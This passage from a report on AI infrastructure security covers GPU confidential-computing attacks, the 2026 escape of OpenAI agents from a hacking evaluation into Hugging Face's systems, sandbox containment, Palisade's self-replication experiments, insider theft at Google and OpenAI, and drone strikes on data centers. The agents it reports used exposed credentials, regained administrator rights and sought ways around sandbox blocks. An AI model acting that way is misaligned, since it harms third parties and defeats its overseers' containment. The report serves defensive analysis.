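5. The GPU produces an attestation, a signed report on the hardware and firmware that are running. The signature depends on a secret key that Nvidia burned into the chip at the factory. The customer's software checks that the chip is genuine and compares the report with Nvidia's published list of correct values.
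6. From then on, the virtual machine encrypts everything it sends to the GPU, which decrypts it inside the protected region. Results come back the same way.

The GPU has to work on readable data, so the weights are not encrypted in its memory. The block on outside access and the chip's construction protect them there. The H100's memory sits in the same sealed package as its processor, and opening the package to tap the connections would probably destroy the chip.

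Gu and colleagues tested one H100 from the position of a hostile operator who controls the server. They recovered no weights or customer data, but found that some control information was unencrypted. An operator could see when the driver sent commands to the GPU and sometimes infer what kind they were, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them. The duration of some transfers revealed their size. The signals confirming that old data had been erased were also unprotected. The researchers could not check how Nvidia protects the customer's data and programs on the way to the GPU, because that software is closed-source. They reported the problems to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the control information.

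The link between GPUs is a more practical gap for AI companies. When Gu and colleagues ran their tests, confidential computing on their server covered only one GPU at a time. Nvidia later let a protected virtual machine use several H100s, but left the traffic between them unencrypted for speed. It planned to encrypt that traffic in the next generation, Blackwell.

### Physical access

The server's main memory is easier to tap than the GPU's, because it consists of separate modules that plug into sockets. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they put a device between a memory module and its socket and recorded everything that passed through. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

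The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. By recognizing repeated results, the researchers worked out the secret keys the processor uses to sign its attestations. An operator with those keys can make an unprotected machine pass the customer's checks and then read the data the customer sends to it. The GPU's protection fails too, because it depends on the virtual machine being genuine.

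Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that Nvidia's confidential computing is not meant to stop advanced physical attacks. This exclusion is reasonable for a customer worried about a dishonest administrator at a large cloud, where guards and cameras make it hard to open a server unnoticed. It is a much bigger problem for governments that want to use the same technology to check what an AI company does with its chips, because the operator then owns the building and may have a strong reason to cheat. Monfared and colleagues therefore looked for signs of GPU use that do not rely on trusted hardware, such as how quickly a GPU solves a puzzle that it can finish on time only if it is not busy with other work. They present these signs as rough indicators that cannot prove how a chip was used.

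| Threat | Effect of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| An administrator, or a hacker who controls the server, tries to read the customer's data | Blocks it |
| Someone records the traffic between the processor and the GPU | Hides the data, but not all control information or timing |
| The operator substitutes a fake GPU or altered firmware | Reveals it, if the customer checks the attestation |
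| Someone taps the link between H100s | None |
| Someone attaches a recording device to main memory | None against TEE.fail |
| The operator shuts the server down | None |
| A thief uses the customer's own credentials | None |

Confidential computing would not have stopped the intruders who used Fireworks' internal credentials because, like the thief in the last row of the table, they had the same access as the customer.

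### How much these attacks matter today

Outside research, nobody is publicly known to have used Rowhammer on a GPU, exploited a PAGE404-style leak or attacked Nvidia's confidential computing. Such attacks could have gone unnoticed, since a flipped bit looks like a hardware fault and a side channel leaves almost no trace, but criminals have had much easier options.

A ShadowRay attacker needed one web request to run a command on someone else's cluster. The testers of the 25 GPU clouds needed an afternoon to break into a shared one using published flaws. GPUThor took four days on a single card with error correction on, and working out how the memory behaves had taken far longer. The attacker also has to rent space on the right model of card, and usually on the server that holds something worth stealing. A customer who rents bare metal already has administrator rights on the server and gains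 little from the attack.

Published code makes these attacks easier, because anyone who can adapt it can skip most of the research. The GPUBreach code is public, and The Next Web reported that the GPUThor exploit would be released on November 15. Providers that rent out Ampere workstation cards in containers with error correction off are most at risk, because the takeover takes about a minute in that setup.

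These providers can turn on error correction and the IOMMU and give each GPU to one tenant at a time. Error correction no longer guarantees safety, but it lengthens an attack from a minute to several days, and failed attempts show up as errors and crashes. Providers should watch for sudden jumps in the card's corrected-error count, though Lin and colleagues found that the counter largely stops after a few thousand.

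Most of these attacks do not yet apply to a training cluster with H100s or newer chips and one customer per server, so defenders' time is better spent on patching and protecting credentials. A state intelligence service might still find hardware attacks worth the effort against a lab that has already closed the easier ways in.

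## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI models under training and evaluation left their test environment and entered other companies' systems, chiefly those of Hugging Face. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack. The models, running as agents, searched for the answers to the test, some of which were hosted by Hugging Face. Hugging Face's defenders recognized the kind of intrusion but were not used to its pace. OpenAI's problem was more unusual because its own staff had started the job that carried out the intrusion.

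### Nine days to identify the intruder

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags suspicious network activity in the test environment. Staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue. |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and takes it offline. |
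| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI leads to another investigation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were the source and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part publicly. |

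Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The last of the agents' actions it could reconstruct was on Monday, July 13, so it probably detected them around then, about two days after they got in. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect its agents to the intrusion. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, wrote that OpenAI did not contact Hugging Face until July 20. OpenAI says it had been in touch on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its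 own data.

### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face, according to OpenAI. They gained administrator rights on at least one server and equivalent rights over a whole Kubernetes cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Customers lost much less than this access would have allowed, and a criminal with the same access would very likely have taken more than test answers. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and some records of searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or published software.

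The agents also worked from a machine on the open internet at Modal Labs, a New York cloud platform for AI work. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Nolan that a customer had put a service online without requiring a login, so anyone could use it to run code. Bubna said that "Modal's platform was not compromised in any way", and OpenAI's account is consistent with this. The agents took control of the customer's container but did not break out of it.

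ShadowRay's victims had made the same mistake as Modal's customer, leaving a service open, and they lost computing time as a result. OpenAI's agents instead used the customer's open service as a base for attacking another company. Hugging Face was able to recover some of the agents' logs from that service.

OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used credentials already exposed on the internet to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read the contents of the remaining two.

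### Ordinary gaps at both companies

The agents got into Hugging Face through the service that automatically opens uploaded datasets so that visitors can look through them. Few parts of the company are more exposed to strangers. The machines running the service had production credentials in their settings. A service that opens strangers' files should hold as few secrets as possible, because one of the files will eventually be malicious.

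The credentials also gave too much access. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, a security vendor's summary, lists excessive privileges and long-lived credentials among the weaknesses. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* describes one credential that gave access to everything when it should have been limited to one thing. The agents used these credentials to move from the exposed machines into several internal clusters, so the barriers between the clusters were weak as well.

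Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion. But the agents had spread during a weekend, which presumably slowed the company's response. It later changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day.

At OpenAI, each test job ran in its own container with no direct route to the internet. But the jobs needed to install software, so they could reach an internal package service that had internet access. Many jobs logged in to it with the same credential. Security engineer Horatau (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the service could not tell those jobs apart, however well their containers were isolated.

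OpenAI also had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27, on-call staff correctly identified the test causing an alert but advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem after the July outage. But the clean-up had left key material where other jobs could read it, and on July 19 agents running a different internal model used it to regain administrator rights.

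| Control | Hugging Face's changes | OpenAI's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Replaced the affected ones, then a wider set as a precaution | Removed the shared credential from new jobs, and later the package service itself |
| Permissions | Tightened the rules on what may start on its clusters | Now requires risky code to run inside virtual machines |
| Network separation | Restricted access between zones with different levels of trust | Is putting two independent barriers around risky jobs and closing indirect routes to the internet |
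| Alerting | Pages a responder within minutes, on any day | Pages staff day and night for the most severe alerts |

Hugging Face also fixed the flaws in its dataset processing and rebuilt the compromised servers. OpenAI's most useful change may be a new rule that staff who receive a page must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule did not exist on June 27, when staff received a true alert.

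OpenAI says that its current monitoring software, which examines the agents' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI knew what to look for when it made this assessment, so the test favored the system.

By July 23, OpenAI had reports that every job using the family of research models involved had stopped, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version that had been running with little traffic. It is now building tools that can stop tests across the company by type of job, agent or task.

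### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Hugging Face had to analyze about 17,600 actions spread over four and a half days, some of them decoys. Its team used language models to analyze the logs and first tried leading commercial ones, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the filters could not distinguish the victim from the attacker. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies whose models were unavailable.

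The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. That would be a good reason to use a local model even if the commercial ones had done the analysis, since sending a log full of live passwords to a supplier creates another copy to protect.

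Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) goes further and calls effective defense impossible without the switch. This is an overstatement, because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and people can read logs, though slowly. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safety filters, and it advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. OpenAI has since accepted Hugging Face into a program that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models, but the program is of little help to a company that applies during an attack.

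Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the broader case for open models by arguing that they may help attackers more than defenders in some areas. The July incident is not enough to determine whether he is right, because the attacking models were OpenAI's own, running with reduced safeguards.

Agents leave recognizable traces, at least for now. In a review, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, noted that the agents repeated steps that had already worked, followed clever moves with pointless commands, and produced thousands of lines of invented log text. The agents also left encryption keys behind, which a careful human intruder would try to avoid.

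### Containing the work inside a training environment

Most cluster protections are designed to keep outsiders out, on the assumption that jobs submitted by the lab's own engineers are safe. That assumption fails for agents, which run commands, install software and keep trying things until a task is done. A training environment therefore also has to contain the jobs running inside it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends treating every agent as a privileged insider with firm limits on what it can do.

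The tools for containing agents are old ones, such as virtual machines, a separate credential for each job, and blocked outgoing connections, which also keep cryptocurrency miners from reaching their pools. The risk comes from exceptions to these restrictions, because more access makes training more useful but less safe. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, told ChinaTalk that labs want training tasks to resemble real work, and real programmers download packages.

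A lab can copy the packages in advance and serve them from a machine with no outside connection, but some tasks will then need a file that nobody copied. OpenAI had a similar problem on May 8, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that linked to documents on Google Drive. The sandbox blocked the links, and the agent spent a long time looking for a way around the block. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. Checking that every task can be finished inside the sandbox would remove one reason for agents to try to get around its restrictions.

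Agents become harder to contain as their number grows. Saxe says that training on long tasks takes thousands or tens of thousands of copies of a model working in parallel. If 10,000 copies test a barrier that stops 99.9% of them, ten get through. A second, equally good barrier with unrelated weaknesses cuts the expected number to 0.01, but it adds almost nothing if both barriers depend on the same shared service. The real risk is higher than this calculation implies, because an agent that finds a gap may help the others. OpenAI now plans to use its own models to attack its research environments regularly, since small configuration changes can open gaps that nobody notices.

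OpenAI accepted slower research while it put stricter controls in place. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had broken into outside systems (Egan 2026, *Godfather of AI*), so other labs have had to consider the same trade-off. It is still unclear who bears the losses when containment fails. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent, and the dispute ended with Hugging Face joining OpenAI's defender program.

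### Sutskever's warning about neoclouds

Agents that break into companies for test answers could also do it for computing power. In September 2026, Ilya Sutskever predicted that the next rogue agents would target a neocloud to copy themselves. Asianet Newsable quotes his reason: "Neoclouds have limited cybersecurity." He urged neoclouds to strengthen their defenses and asked companies with strong cybersecurity models to help.

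A neocloud is a sensible target because it has thousands of chips that could run a large model, while most hijacked servers have none, and the SemiAnalysis test found serious faults at several neoclouds. The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food* describes experiments in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, showed that recent open models can take over new servers through known flaws, install themselves there and prompt their copies to continue. A closed model would first have to steal its own weights from the lab that trained it.

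The July intrusion was not a full escape. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape, which was still hypothetical in October, from breaking out of a test environment and breaking into other systems, which have both happened. AI leaders disagree about how close full escape is. According to Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Amodei thought in September that a more capable group of agents could seize large parts of the internet within six to twelve months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the incidents early warning shots but said current systems were not yet capable of the larger harms.

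Several security specialists think much simpler measures would have prevented the July intrusion. Saxe says better sandboxing and people watching the models would have stopped it. Akamai says none of the intrusion's steps would have seemed unusual in a 2015 security test. The Cloud Security Alliance disagrees, saying that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents. All three have a commercial interest in the question, since Saxe co-founded a security company, Akamai sells security products and the Alliance sells training.

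The best argument for the Alliance's side is that the agents found flaws nobody knew about, which patching can't fix. Horatau answers that people who build sandboxes, such as the ones in web browsers, have long assumed that somebody will break them, so they limit what an attacker can reach afterward. OpenAI put a service with internet access within reach of every job and let the test continue after an alert. On the July evidence, the basic measures would probably have been enough if they had included that kind of separation as well as patching.

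Neoclouds should therefore start with the same basics, whichever side is right about the future, though Saxe says that what keeps training safe today won't be enough in a year.

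## The Google engineer who copied AI supercomputer designs

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied the designs of the company's AI supercomputers for about a year. Security teams call theft by an employee who already has access an insider threat. It is harder to spot than the Fireworks AI theft, in which outsiders used stolen credentials, because an employee's login, laptop and location all look normal. Ding's trial produced an unusually full public record of how he copied the designs.

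### A year of notes

Ding joined Google in May 2019 after working at two American chip design companies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he developed software that helped GPUs work efficiently in Google's data centers. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware, the software that ran it and the AI models it supported.

The engineer began moving documents out of Google on May 21, 2022. He copied text and screenshots from internal pages into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google account. The Wire China, a business magazine that covered the trial, reported that he uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 within three months. By the spring of 2023 he had copied 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical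 of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors classed 105 of them as trade secrets, meaning they were valuable because Google kept them secret.

In the month of his first upload, Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup that soon offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he started his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for running large AI clusters. He did not tell Google about either company. That November he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, with a slide describing him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a platform of tens of thousands of chips. Days later he sent his colleagues a document about Google's platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

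### Why he took designs and no model

The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories, which cover three kinds of equipment. None of the categories contains model weights. The last column of the table is an inference from what the documents describe.

| Equipment | What the documents cover | Use to someone building a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips | Instruction sets, internal specifications, the machines that hold the chips, and the software that assigns work to them | Designing a chip that replaces Nvidia's |
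| GPUs bought from another company | Google's custom servers and the software that links thousands of GPUs | Getting more work out of chips that many companies can buy |
| SmartNIC, a network card that takes over work from the server's processor | A custom chip on the card and its software | Moving data between servers without delay |

Ding had these documents through his job, and his prospective employers were asking about them. He started copying them six months before ChatGPT came out. A recruiter had told him that the Chinese company Meituan turned him down because he lacked experience in GPU research and development.

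A rival that buys chips still has to make thousands of them work on one job. Prosecutors argued that the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. Companies in China have a further reason to want the designs because US export rules limit which chips they can buy. The designs would also stay useful longer than a stolen model. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights covers similar know-how.

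The documents were probably worth less to a buyer than the decade of work that prosecutors said went into them. One company that considered hiring Ding worried that Google's engineers might not adapt elsewhere because its systems were so tightly integrated. In April 2023, after Ding had copied most of the files, an investor turned down his Rongshu project and wanted more detail on how it would be built. An expert for the defense found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Still, knowing which designs had worked would save a competent team a lot of time.

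### How Google found out

On December 2, 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. The files included information about Google employees, so the security team suspected he was planning to change jobs and take colleagues with him.

A Google investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed Ding by video on December 8. It was 1 am in China, and Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding denied having another job or looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material, and Fuller closed the case without knowing about the earlier uploads.

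Ding then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, and resigned on December 26. Around December 29, someone outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access and locked his laptop remotely. It then searched his network history and found the year of uploads. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before the flight.

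### Convictions, acquittal and appeals

A grand jury first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. The 2025 indictment raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts after less than three hours of deliberation.

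His lawyers argued that he had taken notes to remember his own work, and that many people in Silicon Valley plan a company before leaving their employer. They said he "never used," transferred or tried to sell the documents, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone. The lawyers also disputed that the documents were trade secrets, because the law requires the owner to take reasonable steps to protect a secret. They said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that the company labeled confidential material incoherently.

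Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he threw out the espionage convictions because the uploads at issue ended in April 2023, while the government's evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors also pointed to the December download, but Chhabria said they had never presented it to the jury as a theft. His reasoning about the dates is persuasive, though it leaves only a narrow distinction between an engineer who steals for his own company and one whose company then looks for state customers.

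On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years and the defense for home confinement (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

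The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding was appealing his own conviction. That month the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus, the startup program that had accepted it, and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors say Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital, but the agreement does not prove that Zhisuan received any money.

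### Which controls would have caught him

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". This criticism is fair for the December interview but less so for the first uploads. Google had most of the usual controls, and they failed in different ways.

According to the indictment, access to the trade secrets was already limited, at least on paper, to employees whose duties related to the subject. The defense's figure of 160,000 covers many of the documents Ding copied, so both claims could be true of different files. Narrower access would have reduced what he could take, since an engineer working mainly on GPU software had little obvious need for the design of a chip on a network card, but he could still have copied whatever his job required. It would also slow down honest engineers.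 A training job may run slowly because of the chip, the network or the scheduler, and an engineer who has to request each set of documents may wait days to find out which.

A ban on uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have stopped the method Ding used for a year. Google monitored uploads with software that relied partly on clues such as the author's identity and the folder a file came from. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that copying and pasting had removed those clues. A rule based on the destination would not need them, but it would have to distinguish personal from work accounts on Google Drive, and it would be slightly less convenient for employees. Ding could still have photographed his screen, but at ten seconds a page, 14,000 pages would have taken him about 39 hours.

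Google's software records six million uploads and downloads a day. If it flagged one in 10,000 as unusual, investigators would get 600 alerts a day, and spending 15 minutes on each would occupy about 19 people full time. Ding's first 129 files were 0.002% of a day's events, too few to stand out in the company's total, but they might well have stood out against his own record or that of colleagues doing the same work. This kind of monitoring reduces trust, because the company has to profile everyone's habits and will end up questioning people with innocent reasons. Ding gave such a reason in December when he said he wanted evidence of his work.

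An easier measure is to search an employee's full upload history before closing any case like his. A search on December 8 would have found more than 1,000 files before he downloaded them to his own computer, and three weeks before the tip. It might have taken an investigator a day, and it would have required no new surveillance of anyone else because Google already kept the logs.

Requiring two people to approve an action works best for rare and dangerous actions, such as copying finished weights or changing who has access. Engineers read design documents all day, and needing a colleague's approval each time would stop their work. If Google had required approval only for large exports, Ding would have needed a colleague to approve his, but that might not have stopped him because some colleagues approve requests without asking why.

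Google's contract barred employees from outside work in Google's own fields but relied on them to report it. A search of public startup announcements would have found Ding in late November 2023, when MiraclePlus published his biography, months after he had done most of the copying. MiraclePlus could have exposed him sooner by calling Google's switchboard. Instead, it emailed a reference at a Gmail address that, according to prosecutors, Ding had created in the name of a Google vice president.

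Checks on outside work also damage trust if they fall mainly on employees born in China. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which the Biden administration ended in 2022, produced a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. Checking everyone with access to the same documents is fairer and would also catch people leaving for an American rival. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former researcher who it said had admitted taking secrets to bring to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). A judge has twice dismissed a related suit against OpenAI.

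Google had a warning for employees whose badge scans and network logins came from different places, and it should have exposed Ding. His intern scanned Ding's badge at the office on December 4, 6 and 8 while Ding was in China, including on the day of Fuller's late-night interview. Google discovered this only when it reviewed camera footage after the tip. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for colleagues after Google began requiring office attendance. If so, the security team may have learned to ignore such mismatches. Investigating them would take none of engineers' time, but it would also catch people who were only avoiding the attendance rule, and it would have caught Ding only seven months after the main copying ended.

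### A recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

Controls on files don't protect what people say aloud. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with using or trying to use a hidden device to record conversations. A judge has set his trial for January 20, 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026) reports the prosecutors' account. On September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. Investigators think someone put it there two days earlier. Prosecutors allege that the engineer, Alfozan, had searched an internal tool for room capacities and executives' calendars, and that cameras showed him entering the room on October 5 and looking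 behind the television. He had no permission to be there. The same day, security officers found a second recorder in an unattended bag with his ID.

If the account is right, OpenAI found the device in about two days, while Google took 19 months and needed an outside tip. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Google, because a recorder behind a television is easier to recognize than a PDF among millions of uploads. Limits on file access and uploading would not have stopped the recorder. A locked door that opens only for invited staff might have, and so might regular searches of the room, though these measures would somewhat inconvenience the executives who use it. Staff who have to ask for a key may also resent being treated as suspects.

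Like Ding, Alfozan had a one-way ticket out of the United States, according to Constantin (2026). OpenAI says it has found no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer information. Investigators have not established whether the recorder captured anything useful or who would have received it.

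## Drone strikes on data centers in the Gulf in 2026

An attacker can stop a cluster without logging in to it by physically damaging the data center. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, a data center research firm, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers. Iran was retaliating for US and Israeli airstrikes. It later threatened Stargate UAE, a much larger AI cluster that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi.

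### What the drones hit

AWS splits each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centers with their own power and cooling. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over.

At about 4:30 pm local time on March 1, "objects" struck an Amazon data center in one of the company's three UAE zones and started a fire, according to Amazon's first notices, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators. The next day, Amazon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

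Two of Amazon's three UAE zones and one of its zones in Bahrain were out of action. Its rented servers, file storage, databases and the web console that customers use to control them failed or became unreliable. The delivery company Careem, the data company Snowflake and several large UAE banks reported disruptions. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that it was unclear at the time whether the strikes had caused the banks' problems. Reuters has since reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the outages affected some banking operations.

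| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Drones hit the UAE data centers. |
| March 2 | Bahrain loses power in one zone. Amazon expects repairs to take "at least a day". |
| March 3 | Amazon expects a "prolonged" recovery and urges customers to move their work out of the Middle East. |
| Late March | Drone activity disrupts the Bahrain region again. |
| April | Bahrain loses a second zone, which takes the whole region offline. |
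| April 30 | Amazon says restoring both regions will take months and stops billing there. |
| September 15 | Amazon gives up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. |

Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of Amazon's notices, shows that customers in Bahrain's undamaged zones could start and manage servers normally again about eight and a half hours after the first alert. Restoring the machines in the damaged zone depended on repairs to the building, its power and its cooling.

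Amazon first told customers to start replacement servers in another zone of the same region. By March 3, as the damage became clearer, it was telling them to restore their backups in the United States, Europe or Asia and send their traffic there. Most customers in Bahrain moved before the region went offline in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The rest lost whatever they had stored only there. Amazon said the damage exceeded what its systems were designed to withstand, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

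The strikes therefore defeated a design that works well against fires and power cuts, which rarely hit two separate sites in one day, whereas an enemy can choose to hit both. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that even the UAE zone that was working normally on March 3 was among those affected by September.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain facility because AWS hosts US military work there. AWS declined to comment. If the claim is true, civilian customers lost their data because they shared a facility with a military tenant, and tenant isolation does not protect against that.

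### The threats to Stargate UAE

In early April the Revolutionary Guard released a video that zoomed in on an apparently empty spot near Abu Dhabi on Google Maps and then revealed the Stargate site. *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Iran threatened to attack the site if the United States carried out its promise to strike Iranian power plants. The Guard had already named 18 US companies as targets, including the Stargate partners Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco.

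The location in the video appears to have been right. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. The location had not been publicly known, according to the Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

There are no reports that Iran has struck the Stargate UAE site, and construction has continued. Before the war, the first phase was due in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). It was "almost finished" in early October, slightly behind schedule, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The plans for the rest have changed more. Four sources told Reuters that the campus, originally planned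 as a single 10-square-mile site, would probably become a network of data centers across the country. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was "progressing as planned".

Iran repeated the threat in October, when Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, said that data centers, undersea cables and AI facilities would be destroyed if the war started again. He added that Iran had "not yet included these facilities" on its target list, according to Fakti's *Iran threatens to strike US technology infrastructure*. That seems inconsistent with the April video. In late November he told CNN that such attacks could cause a crisis worse than the crash of 1929. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* notes that he offered no evidence, and that the United States is expected to have about half of the world's data center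 market by 2030. Iran has shown that it can damage a data center, but the economic prediction is far-fetched.

### Why an AI cluster is hard to protect

The first phase of Stargate UAE will draw 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips, or about 98 times as many as in the 1,024-GPU cluster described earlier. This phase is a fifth of the first data center and a twenty-fifth of the planned campus. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Nobody can hide the power lines, substations and cooling equipment that a site this large needs.

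Power, cooling and telecommunications are the easiest parts of a data center to break. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, points out in UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables* that an attacker can disable a data center without destroying any servers, because it needs all three without interruption. AI servers tolerate interruptions less well than older servers. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, and the most densely packed racks need liquid cooling. If the pumps stop, the chips have to shut down within minutes.

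Spreading the chips across more sites would make each site less valuable to an attacker, but it would also make training harder. The GPUs exchange results constantly during training, and a signal takes about half a millisecond to cross 100 kilometers of optical fiber, a thousand times longer than to cross a 100-meter hall. Labs can train across several sites by exchanging results less often, but this complicates training. Running a finished model is much easier to spread out, because each request needs only a few servers.

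Replacing damaged equipment is slow because chips are scarce and large transformers are usually built to order, often with a wait of more than a year. Even Amazon, one of the most experienced builders of data centers, was still replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE six months after the strikes.

### What a strike would cost a training run

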